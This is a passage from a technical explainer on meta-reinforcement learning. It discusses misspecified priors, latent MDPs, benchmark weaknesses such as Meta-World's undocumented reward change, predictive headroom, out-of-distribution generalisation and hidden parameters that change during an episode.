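Rimon and colleagues also tried making dream environments from random weighted averages of the training embeddings, which worked less well. The average of two points on a semicircle lies inside it, where goals never appear, and the decoded rewards were indeed less realistic. Filling the gaps helps only if the new environments resemble ones that could occur. Only the goal varied in these tests, so they don't show whether a decoder can generate realistic dynamics for an unseen mass or friction coefficient.

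### What a wrong prior costs as the horizon grows

An agent's estimate of its prior will be slightly wrong, whatever method it uses. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) worked out how much return an agent that uses posterior sampling loses because of this error. They measure the error by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated priors give to any event. If the true chance of a heavy bat is 30% and the agent assumes 35%, ε is 0.05.

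In a slot-machine problem with H plays and average payouts between 0 and 1, posterior sampling with the wrong prior earns at most 2H²ε less than posterior sampling with the right one. At each play, the two agents' beliefs differ by at most 2ε on average, so they choose different machines with a probability of at most 2ε. Over H plays, the probability that they choose differently at least once is therefore at most 2Hε. If they do, the agent with the wrong prior loses at most the whole episode's reward, H, which gives the second factor of H in the bound.

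With ε = 0.001, the possible loss is 0.2 out of 10 over 10 plays, but 20 out of 100 over 100 plays. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this H² growth is unavoidable in the worst case, when there are far more machines than plays and ε is much smaller than 1/H. Their upper bound also applies to POMDPs.

A Bayes-optimal planner is less sensitive. Rimon and colleagues' bound grows only linearly, so the planner loses at most 0.4 from the same error over 100 plays. Its policy is optimal for a slightly wrong prior, whereas posterior sampling is generally not optimal even for the prior it uses. Each bound compares an agent with the same kind of agent using the true prior, so the two bounds have different baselines.

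If the prior gives the true environment some probability, it stops mattering to posterior sampling over a very long episode because the evidence eventually outweighs it. A wrong prior harms performance in episodes too short for that to happen, which are also the episodes where meta-training is most useful.

Simchowitz and colleagues also calculated how many episodes an agent needs to learn a prior from experience, without being told the payout rates. The agent has to play the same machine at least twice in an episode. If it plays once per episode and wins half the time, it cannot tell whether every machine pays out half the time, or half of the machines always pay and the rest never do. If the payout rates of A machines are independent and follow a standard two-parameter family, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as A² ÷ ε². Doubling the horizon requires ε to be four times smaller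 to keep the same guarantee, which takes 16 times as many episodes. This is a large increase but not an exponential one, because the family has only two unknown numbers per machine.

As in the rooms example, an accurate prior doesn't make posterior sampling seek out information. In one of their simulations, four of the 20 machines paid poorly but could reveal which of the others paid best, and posterior sampling never played them. An algorithm that looks one step ahead did play them, and it soon performed almost as well with a learned prior as with the true one.

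### When nobody says which environment it was

Tamar, Rimon and their colleagues assume that the learner can practise in each training environment for as long as it likes, knowing which one it is in. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues drop this assumption in *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021). In a latent MDP, each episode takes place in one of M environments, chosen at random, and the learner is never told which. The number of episodes needed to learn a good policy can then grow exponentially with M.

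Their proof uses a kind of combination lock. Suppose there are 8 environments, 10 actions and 8 steps. Only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1, and only in environment 1. All other rewards are zero. A wrong action in environment 1 leads to a dead end, so if it were the only environment, the learner could find the right actions one at a time. With all 8 environments, each action at each of the first seven steps leads to a dead end in exactly one of the remaining environments, which is environment 1 if the action is wrong and a different one if it is right. Dead ends are therefore equally common after right and wrong actions, and the learner has to try most of the 100 million sequences. In general, the number of episodes needed grows at least as fast as (S × A ÷ M)^M.

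This difficulty is separate from a shortage of training environments, since the lock has only eight. It disappears if someone reveals the environment's identity at the end of each episode. Kwon and colleagues gave an algorithm for that case whose total regret over K episodes grows as the square root of K and only polynomially in the numbers of states, actions and environments. The learner usually has this information in meta-training, because engineers know which simulated robot or patient produced each trajectory.

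Without labels, the learner can still succeed if the environments are easy to tell apart. Kwon and colleagues require that, for every state and action, the probabilities of what happens next differ by a total of at least δ between any two environments. Quite short episodes can then be enough to identify the environment, although halving δ makes the required length 16 times greater. The learner also needs a fairly accurate initial model, or further assumptions that let it build one. In a simulation with seven environments, a learner that started with a good model and had to infer each environment's identity did as well as one that was told it. When the inferring learner started with a poor model, it settled on a worse policy.

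### Why practical problems are easier

The worst cases depend on features that most physical problems lack. In the family with binary names, changing one digit can reverse the right decision, so experience in one environment provides no guidance in its neighbours. By contrast, a 1.01 kg bat needs nearly the same swing as a 1 kg bat. When the best policy changes gradually with a few hidden parameters, the training environments only need to be spaced closely enough to cover the range of those parameters.

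The agent with the incomplete table also makes only one decision, so it can't correct a mistake. Tamar and colleagues point out that if it stays in the same environment for k episodes, it can try an action in the first, see the result, and choose correctly from then on. It then makes at most one mistake in k episodes, regardless of which environments it trained on. More generally, an agent with enough time can learn from experience in the new environment, so the number of training environments matters most for adapting within the first episode.

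Kwon and colleagues' separation condition approximately holds when the hidden feature is mass or wind, because either one affects nearly every movement. It fails for a hidden goal, so labels matter more in that case.

Neural networks may also generalise better than the bounds imply. The bounds apply to exactly optimal policies, while networks trained by gradient descent tend to find smoother solutions, at least in supervised learning. Tamar and colleagues expect this tendency to help in reinforcement learning too, but have not proved it.

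Engineers can't predict from these results how many environments a particular problem needs, so they have to measure it by testing the agent on environments kept out of training. The number varies widely. About 40 goals were enough on the semicircle, where nearby goals call for nearly the same search, but more than 600 tile sequences were not enough for Humplik and colleagues' rolling ball. A hidden sequence is more like a binary name than a point on a curve, because changing one tile can make the next move wrong.

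## Do the standard benchmarks require inference?

A benchmark can vary a mass or a friction coefficient without giving the agent any reason to infer it, as cartpole does when only the pole changes. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) prove that for any two environments with the same states and actions, either one policy is optimal in both or the best actions differ in some state reachable in both. In their smallest example, the same action from the same state leads to a reward of 10 in one environment and 1 in another, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot be optimal in both.

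Even then, an agent may not need memory, because its observations may already show which environment it is in. A benchmark tests inference from experience only if the agent reaches states that look alike in two environments but require different actions. The table describes the most common benchmarks. For running and walking, it lists the numbers of environments that *MetaDiffuser* (2023) uses, but other papers split them differently.

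| Benchmark | What varies | Training and test environments |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahDir | Direction a two-legged robot should run | The same two for both |
| HalfCheetahVel | Speed it should run at | 30 speeds for training, 10 others for testing |
| Walker-Param, Hopper-Param | Mass, inertia, damping and friction | 30 settings for training, 10 others for testing |
| CARL | Physical features such as gravity and friction | Chosen by the researcher |
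| Meta-World ML10, ML45 | The job a robot arm has to do, and the positions of objects and goals | 10 or 45 training tasks, 5 held-out tasks |

### Running robots

HalfCheetahDir does require inference, because the robot's state doesn't show which direction earns reward. But the inference is easy, and the task has only two directions, so no unseen environment is left for testing.

HalfCheetahVel tests agents on new target speeds, but the inference is not much harder. The reward falls as the robot's speed departs from the target. If a robot running at 1 m/s loses 0.5 points for being 0.5 m/s off, the target must be 0.5 or 1.5 m/s, and a step at another speed shows which. The robot's state includes its speed, so once it reaches the target, it can hold that speed without remembering anything. A few training environments may also be enough. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage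 Weighting* (2020), an agent that adapts by gradient descent did reasonably well after training on recorded data from only three target speeds.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls inference "generally trivial" on such narrow families, which makes it hard to tell whether a method can learn to explore systematically. These benchmarks can still separate methods that adapt within the first episode from methods that need several, as they did with variBAD and PEARL. Only the reward varies, so they don't test whether a method can infer dynamics.

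Walker-Param and Hopper-Param have the opposite weakness. Their many hidden physical parameters are harder to identify than a direction, but a single gait may work well enough for most of their values. When Grooten and colleagues varied the wind on a walking robot, a policy without memory scored almost as high as SPARC. A high score on this kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence of inference unless the same paper shows that a policy without inference does worse. Papers such as *MATE* (2026) still use both kinds of test.

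### Showing the agent the hidden parameter

Researchers can test whether a hidden parameter matters by showing it to the agent and seeing whether the agent improves. Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a benchmark library that makes this easy. It adds 145 adjustable features to existing environments, including simulated robots, a video game and an RNA design problem. Of these features, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward. Researchers can choose which features vary, over what range, and whether the agent sees their values.

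Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on a standard pendulum, then changed one feature at a time. The agent did equally well when they changed the limits on its starting angle and speed. It did badly on many settings of gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed and the length of a time step. A benchmark that varied only the starting angle and speed would look randomised but be no harder.

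They then trained agents with and without access to the varying feature, with mixed results. On a walking robot moving through a fluid of varying viscosity, the agent given the viscosity learned faster, reached a higher return and failed less often in testing. On pendulums of varying length, access to the length made no meaningful difference on average, and the agent without it did far better in some of the test environments. On cartpole with varying gravity and pole length, the agent without this information did much better overall. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of gravity and length cancelled out, so the agent didn't need either value.

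A null result in such a comparison can mean that the parameter doesn't matter or that the agent failed to use it. Benjamins and colleagues added the extra numbers directly to the observation, and they acknowledge that a learned embedding might work better.

They also compared 64 specialists, each trained on one pole length, with a single agent that was trained on all 64 lengths and couldn't see which one it had. On cartpole, the single agent scored at least 30 points less on average and completed about 40% fewer episodes. This gap is an imperfect measure of what inference could add, because the single agent had a harder learning problem as well as less information. Cartpole seems to need little inference, so the harder learning problem may account for much of the gap.

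### Ten or forty-five jobs for a robot arm

In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) objected that an agent trained only to run in different directions is unlikely to quickly learn something else, such as opening a door. Their benchmark has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, and the positions of objects and goals vary within each task. In the simplest test, ML1, the agent trains on 50 arrangements of a single task and then has to find hidden goals in 50 new arrangements of it. ML10 and ML45 test the agent on new tasks without identifying the task.

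ML1 fits the hidden-parameter model well because a few coordinates describe what varies between tasks. ML10 and ML45 fit it less well because they include tasks, such as reaching for a puck and opening a window, that aren't related by a small change in a parameter. The table gives success rates from an updated version of the Meta-World paper.

| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, new tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, new tasks |
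|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 14.5% | 22% |

RL² learned most of the training tasks in ML10 but succeeded only about a third of the time on new ones. It may have failed to identify the new tasks, or it may have identified them but lacked the skill to complete them. PEARL did badly even on the training tasks, so its low scores on new ones are little evidence of how well it generalises. ML10 and ML45 test inference, exploration and motor skill together, so the success rate doesn't show which of them failed.

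Success doesn't prove that the agent inferred the task from experience, either. The agent observes the objects' positions, which could reveal the task. Yu and colleagues randomised the positions partly so that an agent couldn't memorise that any object in a certain place is a door.

The benchmark also has few training tasks for the variety it requires. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* suggests that reliable adaptation to new tasks may require tens of thousands of training tasks. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that MAML performed about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 tasks, so adding a few dozen may not help much.

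Papers use ML10 in different ways. *MATE* measures how well an agent handles new arrangements of the training tasks, while You and Kurniawati test GLiBRL on the five held-out tasks. A higher score on *MATE*'s test therefore doesn't mean better generalisation to new tasks.

### Two reward functions under one name

McLean and colleagues found a more serious obstacle to comparing Meta-World results. Sometime after the benchmark's release, its developers replaced the reward functions without documenting the change. In a task where the arm picks up an object and puts it somewhere else, the old function gave about 1,200 points per step on success, while the new one gives 10. Researchers later copied scores from earlier papers without noticing that the rewards differed.

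The effect was large for methods that are given the task's identity. On ten such tasks, the published success rates were 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for an older method, Soft Modularization, but MOORE had been trained on the new rewards and Soft Modularization on the old ones. When McLean and colleagues ran both on the new rewards, Soft Modularization scored 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%, so MOORE's apparent lead of 17 points disappeared.

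McLean and colleagues also tested MAML and RL², two methods that adapt to unfamiliar tasks, on ML10 and ML45. MAML did equally well with either reward function. RL² matched it on the new rewards but did much worse on the old ones. They attribute this to RL² taking the raw reward as an input, which makes the network hard to train when rewards are very large. For an agent that uses rewards as evidence about its environment, changing their scale alters what it observes as well as what it tries to maximise. Researchers could therefore conclude that MAML adapts better than RL² if they used the old rewards, but would find no difference with the new ones.

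*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already traced the difference between its baseline scores and the original ones to the new rewards. The revised benchmark offers both versions of the rewards, and McLean and colleagues advise researchers to state which version they use and to rerun competing methods instead of copying their scores. You and Kurniawati used the new rewards for GLiBRL, as had all the methods they compared it with.

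Even with the same rewards, some scores aren't comparable. McLean and colleagues give an agent 10 episodes to adapt before measuring its success, whereas You and Kurniawati measure its performance in the first episode.

### Predictive headroom

None of these benchmarks measures how much there is to infer. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose a measure for hidden dynamics, which they call predictive headroom. It is the information that θ adds about the next state once the current state and action are known:

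headroom = I(θ; s′ | s, a)

To calculate it, they compare two predictors. One knows θ and uses the true transition function, T(s′ | s, a, θ). The other knows only the state and action, so the best it can do is average the transition functions of all the environments:

average prediction = average over θ ~ d(θ | s, a) of T(s′ | s, a, θ)

Here d(θ | s, a) is the share of visits to that state and action that come from environment θ. Headroom is the KL divergence from the first prediction to the second, averaged over everything the agent visits. It equals the most that knowing θ could reduce the log loss of one-step predictions.

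The bat example shows two ways headroom can be low. The first row uses the earlier numbers, where 70% of bats are light and a push gives the expected response 80% of the time. The other two rows each change one thing.

| Situation | Headroom |
|---|---|
| The original example | 0.164 |
| Light bats move fast 55% of the time, heavy ones 45% | 0.004 |
| The state already shows, with 98% certainty, that the bat is light | 0.016 |

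In the second row, the environments barely differ, so knowing which one the robot is in hardly improves its prediction. In the third row, they differ as much as before, but the state already reveals θ. In either case, an encoder could improve the prediction only a little.

Both can happen in the same environment. Smirnov and colleagues describe a grid with a hidden wind that pushes the agent towards one wall. Once the agent is against that wall, the wind can't move it any further, so it doesn't affect the next state. In the open, it does, but it also carries the agent downwind, so the agent's position is evidence of the wind's direction.

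### Wind, resistance and a hidden attractor

Smirnov and colleagues measured headroom in three simple environments, using 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting. In Wind, an agent moves around a walled 6 × 6 area, and a hidden wind of random strength may push it one cell along each axis after every action. Resistance uses the same area, but each action fails with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9. In Attractor, one of four hidden points pulls on a moving mass, and the agent sees the mass's position and velocity.

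They calculated three numbers for each environment. The first compares the transition functions at a fixed set of states and actions, with every θ weighted by the prior. The second uses the states and actions the agent visited but keeps the prior weights. The third is the headroom, which also accounts for what each visited state reveals about θ.

| Environment | Fixed states and actions | Visited, prior weights | Visited, actual weights (headroom) |
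|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The headroom is low in all three environments, but for different reasons. In Resistance, a different failure probability changes the next state only slightly, wherever the agent goes. In Attractor, moving the attractor changes the next state a great deal. Identifying which of four equally likely points is the attractor takes log 4 = 1.39 nats of information, and a single transition would provide 1.006 of them to an agent with no other clue. This amount is the same from any position away from the boundaries, because moving the attractor shifts the next state equally from each of them. But the pull builds up in the mass's position and velocity, so after a few steps the state already contains most of the information that θ would add.

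In Wind, both causes lower the figure. Moving from the fixed states to the visited ones lowers it by 29%, because the agent spends a lot of time where the wind has less effect. Accounting for what those states reveal about θ removes 88% of the remainder. Part of this second drop could instead come from uneven data. Episodes in Wind end when the agent reaches a goal, so winds that keep it away from the goal produce longer episodes and more of the data. If a few winds dominate the data, θ is easier to guess even without the state. Attractor avoids this problem because all its episodes have the same length.

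If the state reveals θ, erasing the state should raise the headroom. Smirnov and colleagues tested this by moving the agent to a random state at regular intervals without changing θ.

| Reset | Wind | Attractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Position only, every 10 steps | Not tested | 0.143 |
| Full, every 10 steps | 0.411 | 0.473 |
| Full, every 2 steps | 0.723 | Not tested |

In Wind, a full reset also changes the direction the agent faces, and in Attractor it also sets the velocity to zero. Resetting only the position in Attractor made little difference, which suggests the velocity held much of the evidence about θ. The resets also change which states the agent visits, so they don't isolate the effect of erasing evidence. In Wind, frequent resets raised the headroom above the 0.620 in the earlier table, which erasing evidence alone can't explain.

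These results show that randomised dynamics can leave little for an encoder to add, but they don't show how often this happens in the usual benchmarks. All three environments are synthetic, and Smirnov and colleagues knew their exact transition functions. They didn't train any policies, and a trained policy would visit different states from a random one. They also measured only one-step prediction, which can miss small differences that add up over an episode.

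Headroom also leaves out rewards. In HalfCheetahDir, the hidden direction has no effect on the next state, so the headroom is exactly zero, yet an agent that never infers the direction will run the wrong way half the time. Low headroom therefore means that θ adds little to predicting the next state, but θ may still matter for choosing actions.

### Reading a small gain from an encoder

If an encoder improves an agent's return by only 2% on a benchmark with randomised dynamics, the encoder may have failed, or inferring the dynamics may offer little benefit on that benchmark. Smirnov and colleagues recommend reporting headroom alongside the list of randomised parameters so that readers can distinguish these cases.

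If the environments barely differ at the states the agent visits, the benchmark needs different starting states or parameters. A wider range of parameters may not be enough, since headroom in Wind and Attractor stayed low even as the hidden forces grew stronger. If the environments differ but the current state reveals θ, a policy without memory can already adapt. The small gain is then not evidence against inferring θ, because the policy infers it from that state. To test memory, researchers would have to reset the state more often or hide the part that reveals θ, such as the velocity.

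A small gain despite high headroom is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. The encoder may have missed the evidence, the policy may not have used it, or the best action may be the same in every environment. Training an otherwise identical policy on the true θ helps to distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues made a similar comparison with their simulated four-legged robot, and the inferred encoding gave most of the benefit of the true one. If the policy with the true θ does no better than the policy without it, the test can't rank encoders. However, CARL's pendulum and cartpole results suggest that an agent may also fail to benefit from information it could have used.

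A large gain may not come from inference, because an encoder also adds parameters and often an extra training signal. Either can make learning easier, even when headroom is low. To attribute the gain to inference, researchers need to compare the agent with a policy that has the same capacity, data and computing time but no access to the history.

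## What happens when the new environment departs from the training ones?

Most benchmarks draw their test environments from the same distribution as their training environments, but a deployed agent may face environments outside that distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues predicted that variBAD's inference would then be wrong, because the prior or the belief update would no longer fit, and that its policy would fail to interpret beliefs unlike those it received in training. They expected that the encoder and decoder might need further training, along with policy updates or explicit planning.

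### A confident belief in the wrong bat

In an invented example, a robot trains on equal numbers of bats weighing 0.5, 1 and 1.5 kg, then picks up a 3 kg sledgehammer. A standard push changes an object's speed by 1 ÷ mass on average, which is 2.00, 1.00 and 0.67 for the three bats and 0.33 for the sledgehammer. Individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows the probability the robot assigns to holding the 1.5 kg bat if every push of the sledgehammer produces exactly the average change.

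| Pushes | Actually holding the 1.5 kg bat | Actually holding the sledgehammer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 80% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 94% | 99.98% |

The robot becomes sure it is holding the 1.5 kg bat faster when it is holding the sledgehammer than when it is holding that bat. A change of 0.33 fits 1.5 kg badly, but it fits the lighter bats much worse, and Bayes' rule only compares the candidates. Further pushes can't correct the mistake, because the prior gives 3 kg a probability of zero and no update can raise it. The robot will therefore swing with about half the force the sledgehammer needs.

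Training doesn't determine a learned encoder's output for a response it has never received. Even if the encoder extrapolates correctly, the policy can still fail. In Perez and colleagues' 2018 test, the embedding correctly placed the two steepest slopes beyond the training range, yet the agent scored little better on them than one without an embedding. The racing policy given the true features of unfamiliar cars also did badly on two of three tracks.

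### New combinations, new values and new factors

A new environment may combine familiar parameter values in a new way. In 2020, Perez and colleagues' four-legged robot coped well with a combination of a broken leg and a running direction that it had encountered only separately in training. The environment may also have a new value of a familiar parameter, either between the training values or beyond them. Finally, something that never varied in training may change, such as the direction in which one joint turns. This is usually the hardest case, because training never required the agent to learn what the change does.

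Papers describe all of these tests as out-of-distribution, but a method that handles values between those seen in training may not help with values outside that range.

### Training in mixtures of learned environments

In *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, Lee and Chung (2021) tested agents only on environments absent from training. In a larger version of variBAD's grid, the hidden goal was in one of 18 cells during training and in one of 27 other cells during testing. The agent had four episodes of 30 steps each and could visit every cell within two episodes.

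VariBAD learned to find the training goals perfectly but failed on most of the test goals. RL² did fairly well on the test goals early in training, then got worse as its policy overfitted to the training goals.

Lee and Chung's method, Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM), trains the policy partly in imaginary environments. Sixteen copies of the agent train in parallel. Fourteen of them act in ordinary training environments, and an encoder like variBAD's infers an embedding for each one. The other two copies receive imaginary rewards, which the decoder predicts from a mixture of the 14 embeddings:

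mixed z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + α₁₄z₁₄

The weights are random and add up to 1. If one environment rewards running east and another rewards running north, an equal mixture of the two should reward running northeast. A setting called β controls how far a mixture can be from the training embeddings. When β is 1, every weight is between 0 and 1, so the mixture stays among those embeddings. When β is larger, some weights can be negative, and the mixture can lie beyond the embeddings. For example, with two environments and a β of 2, each weight can range from −0.5 to 1.5.

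At first the decoder predicted zero reward in the test cells whatever the embedding was, because those cells had never given a reward in training. Lee and Chung therefore applied dropout, which randomly deletes part of a network's input, to the decoder's information about the agent's cell. At a deletion rate of 70%, the decoder had to rely on the embedding, and it began to predict rewards in some of the test cells.

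With this change, LDM reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average. In one example, the agent searched all the training goals in its first episode, moved on to the other cells, and went straight to the goal from the second episode onwards.

LDM also did better than the other methods on three tests with simulated robots.

| What the robot had to infer | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, direction | 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° | The four diagonals |
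| Four-legged robot, distance to the goal | Under 1, or 2.5 to 3 | 1.75 |
| Two-legged robot, speed | 0 to 0.5, or 3 to 3.5 | Five speeds from 0.75 to 2.75 |

VariBAD had the highest returns when Lee and Chung included the test environments in its training. Its failure when they were left out was therefore due to the environments it trained on, not a limit on what its networks could represent.

All of the robot tests used values from a gap in the training range, where mixing should work best. Even in such a gap, a mixture can be unrealistic, as Rimon and colleagues found on the semicircle. To test extrapolation, Lee and Chung used a grid in which some test goals lay outside all the training goals. Raising β improved returns for those outer goals but lowered them for the goals in between. An engineer therefore has to guess how new environments will differ before choosing β. LDM's decoder predicted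 only rewards, so these results don't show that mixing would produce realistic dynamics for an unfamiliar mass or friction coefficient.

### Learning after arrival

Another option is to let the agent continue learning in the new environment. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, point out that a trained encoder carries no guarantee for unfamiliar data. Gradient descent on prediction errors, by contrast, keeps improving a model's fit to whatever data it receives, at least until it reaches a local optimum. Their method, MIER, uses gradient descent to infer the embedding and then retrains the policy:

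1. The agent collects one or two episodes of data, each 200 steps long.
2. It adjusts the embedding, and in some tests the rest of the model, until the model predicts these data well.
3. It takes states stored during meta-training, chooses an action in each, and uses the model to predict the next state and reward in the new environment.
4. It trains the policy on these relabelled transitions.

MIER adjusts its model to correct the faulty inference, and retrains the policy because the policy can't use an unfamiliar embedding. It learns a model of the dynamics as well as the rewards, so it can also relabel the next states, unlike Dorfman and colleagues' reward relabelling. The model predicts only one step from each stored state, so its errors don't build up as they would over a long imagined episode.

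Mendonca and colleagues tested extrapolation in these four ways:

| Robot | Training environments | Test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged, hidden speed | 0 to 1.5 m/s | 2.5 to 3 m/s |
| Four-legged, hidden direction | Three quarters of a circle | The remaining quarter |
| Two-legged, reversed joints | Three of the first five joints reversed | The sixth joint and two others reversed |
| Four-legged, reversed joints | Four of the first seven joints reversed | The eighth joint and three others reversed |

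MIER outperformed PEARL in all four tests, by a large margin when the direction was hidden. But Mendonca and colleagues also measured the effect of distance from the training range in the speed and direction tests, and every method did worse as that distance grew. In an easier speed test, where the training range extended to 2.5 m/s, MIER only matched a method that reweights old data without relabelling it.

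The tests with reversed joints change a factor that never varied in training, since the last joint always worked normally. On the four-legged robot, MIER scored about the same as PEARL when it didn't use relabelling, and better when it did. In both joint tests, the agent adjusted only a five-number embedding and left the rest of the model fixed. The model could therefore represent some of the effect of reversing a joint that was never reversed in training, perhaps because it had learned the effects of reversing other joints. A change unlike anything in training would be a harder test.

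MIER doesn't adapt during the first episode, because it needs at least one episode of data and then a further round of training. That would be too late for a patient who has only one episode. Its guarantee also covers only the data it has collected. If the robot barely moves its last joint while collecting that data, the model can fit the data well and still be wrong about the joint.

### What a mismatch costs in theory

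The bounds on the number of training environments assumed that the new environment came from the same prior. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, removes that assumption. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average return in the training environments exceeds the average return in the test environments by at most

[√(2D) + √(2I₁ ÷ N) + √(2I₂)] ÷ (1 − γ).

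D is the KL divergence from the training distribution of environments to the test distribution. I₁ measures how much the trained agent depends on the particular N environments in its training set. I₂ measures how much information each environment's adapted policy retains about that environment, averaged over the training set. Adding environments from the same training distribution shrinks the I₁ term but leaves D unchanged, so it can't remove the effect of a mismatch between the training and test distributions.

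Even a small mismatch allows a large loss. If 30% of bats are heavy in training and 35% are heavy in testing, D is about 0.0056. With γ = 0.99, the bound then allows a loss of about 11 points out of a possible 100. If 50% are heavy in testing, the possible loss rises to 41. For the sledgehammer, D is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the loss.

Liu also splits D into parts, which shows where a mismatch comes from:

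D ≤ D_start + (H + 1) × the largest value of (D_transitions + D_rewards) over all states and actions

D_start compares the starting states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and the other two terms compare the next states and the rewards. If only the rewards change, the terms for starting states and next states are zero. Earlier bounds, such as Simchowitz and colleagues', combine all these differences in a single number. But because Liu's bound uses the largest difference anywhere, a single state that the agent rarely visits can make the bound useless. This can happen when a hidden goal gives a fixed reward, because moving the goal makes a previously guaranteed reward impossible.

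D is also infinite if some training environments never occur in testing, even when this should do no harm. For example, a robot that has trained on both light and heavy bats should cope perfectly well if it later meets only heavy ones. Liu therefore derives a separate bound for agents that train on a wide range of environments and then face only some of them:

gap ≤ (sum over the N training environments of √(2Iᵢ)) ÷ (number of relevant environments × (1 − γ))

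This analysis draws environments in pairs and trains the agent on one from each pair. Iᵢ measures how much the agent's performance in the relevant environments reveals about which of the two it trained on. A low value means that the choice made little difference, so the agent hasn't memorised the environment it trained on.

This bound shows why adding weakly related training environments may not help much. An unrelated environment adds zero to the sum and isn't counted in the divisor, so it can't lower the bound directly. It can help only by teaching the agent something that also makes its performance in the relevant environments more stable. If it makes that performance less stable, the bound gets worse. So if the agent will mostly meet heavy bats, collecting more heavy bats for training is safer than collecting hundreds of other tools.

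This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that weakly related environments are useless. It also assumes that every test environment belongs to the training set, so it doesn't apply to the sledgehammer. McLean and colleagues found that MAML did about as well after training on 10 robot-arm tasks as on 45, which also suggests that adding environments may help little, although they tested on tasks outside the training set.

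### When the hidden parameter changes during an episode

An agent that relies on θ staying fixed, as hidden-parameter MDPs assume, responds slowly if θ changes during an episode.

*DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) studies parameters, such as a viewer's taste in films or the wear in a robot's joints, that stay constant for a while and then change. The paper calls each constant stretch a session, and the agent can't observe when one ends.

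VariBAD does poorly when the parameters change between sessions within an episode, partly because its decoder has to predict the whole episode from one embedding. In a test on a grid with two visible goals, only one goal gave a reward at any time, and the rewarding goal changed between sessions. VariBAD found the first rewarding goal and stayed there after the reward had moved.

Liang and colleagues' method makes three changes to variBAD:

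- The encoder also estimates when a session ends, and the decoder predicts only the current session.
- The belief at the end of one session determines the prior for the next, so the agent can learn how the parameter tends to change.
- Within a session, an extra loss penalises any step that moves the belief further from the belief at the end of that session.

The table shows average returns.

| Problem | variBAD | Best other competing method | DynaMITE-RL |
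|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, changing goal | 31.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Two-jointed arm, moving goal | −102.4 | −96.2 | −8.4 |
| Two-legged robot, changing direction | −242.5 | −202.4 | −68.5 |
| Two-legged robot, changing speed | −363.5 | −312.3 | −146.0 |
| Two-legged robot, changing speed and wind | −188.5 | −155.3 | −42.8 |
| Robot arm scratching a moving itch | 81.8 | 114.6 | 231.2 |

The link between sessions mattered most. Without it, DynaMITE-RL settled on a policy only slightly better than variBAD's. DynaMITE-RL's advantage also depended on how often the parameter changed. As Liang and colleagues made changes more frequent, variBAD's return dropped sharply while DynaMITE-RL's held up better. When the parameter changed at every step, the two methods did about equally well, because no session was long enough for evidence to build up.

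Ada-Diffuser, a method for learning from recorded data, can handle a parameter that changes at every step. Feng and colleagues prove that four neighbouring observations (the two before the current one, the current one and the next) can be enough to learn the correct belief about the current parameter. The main condition is that different parameter values lead to detectably different transitions. The embedding may encode the true parameter differently, as long as each value has its own code. The theorem does not guarantee that four noisy observations determine the parameter precisely.

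An agent choosing an action doesn't have the next observation yet, so Ada-Diffuser generates a substitute. It plans with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages until a sequence of states and actions remains. For each step of the plan, it does the following:

1. It predicts the parameter from its previous value.
2. It removes some of the noise from the current and next observations.
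3. It uses these rough observations to improve its estimate of the parameter.
4. It removes the rest of the noise using the improved estimate.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a two-legged robot in a wind that changed at every step. They measured how accurately a linear formula could recover the wind from the embedding. The error was 0.28 without the refinement, 0.18 with it, and 0.12 when the model received the real future observations, so the generated future provided more than half the benefit of the real one. The robot's return was −73.5, compared with −103.5 without an embedding and −105.6 for MetaDiffuser, an earlier planner that also infers an embedding. Giving the encoder a much longer history made its estimates worse.

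Ada-Diffuser also did better than a diffusion planner that used DynaMITE-RL's way of inferring the embedding. In two tests where the parameter changed only between episodes, it scored −45.8 against −60.2 when the two-legged robot's target speed was hidden, and 285 against 267 when the four-legged robot's direction was hidden.

In both papers, the hidden parameter changed during training as well as testing. The results show that an agent can learn to expect change, but they don't show that it can handle a kind of change it didn't encounter in training.

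### A partner's strategy as the hidden parameter

When an agent works with a partner, the partner is part of its environment. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) treats the partner's strategy as a hidden parameter that may change mid-episode. Agents using its method, TALENTS, play a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare and deliver meals together.

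An encoder and decoder first learn an embedding of strategies by predicting each player's next few actions in recorded games between artificial players. A clustering algorithm then groups the embeddings into a few distinct strategies. The decoder can imitate a player using any of these strategies, so the agent trains with the imitations and learns how to respond to each strategy.

With a new partner, the agent gives every strategy a weight w, starting with equal weights. After each of the partner's actions, it makes two updates:

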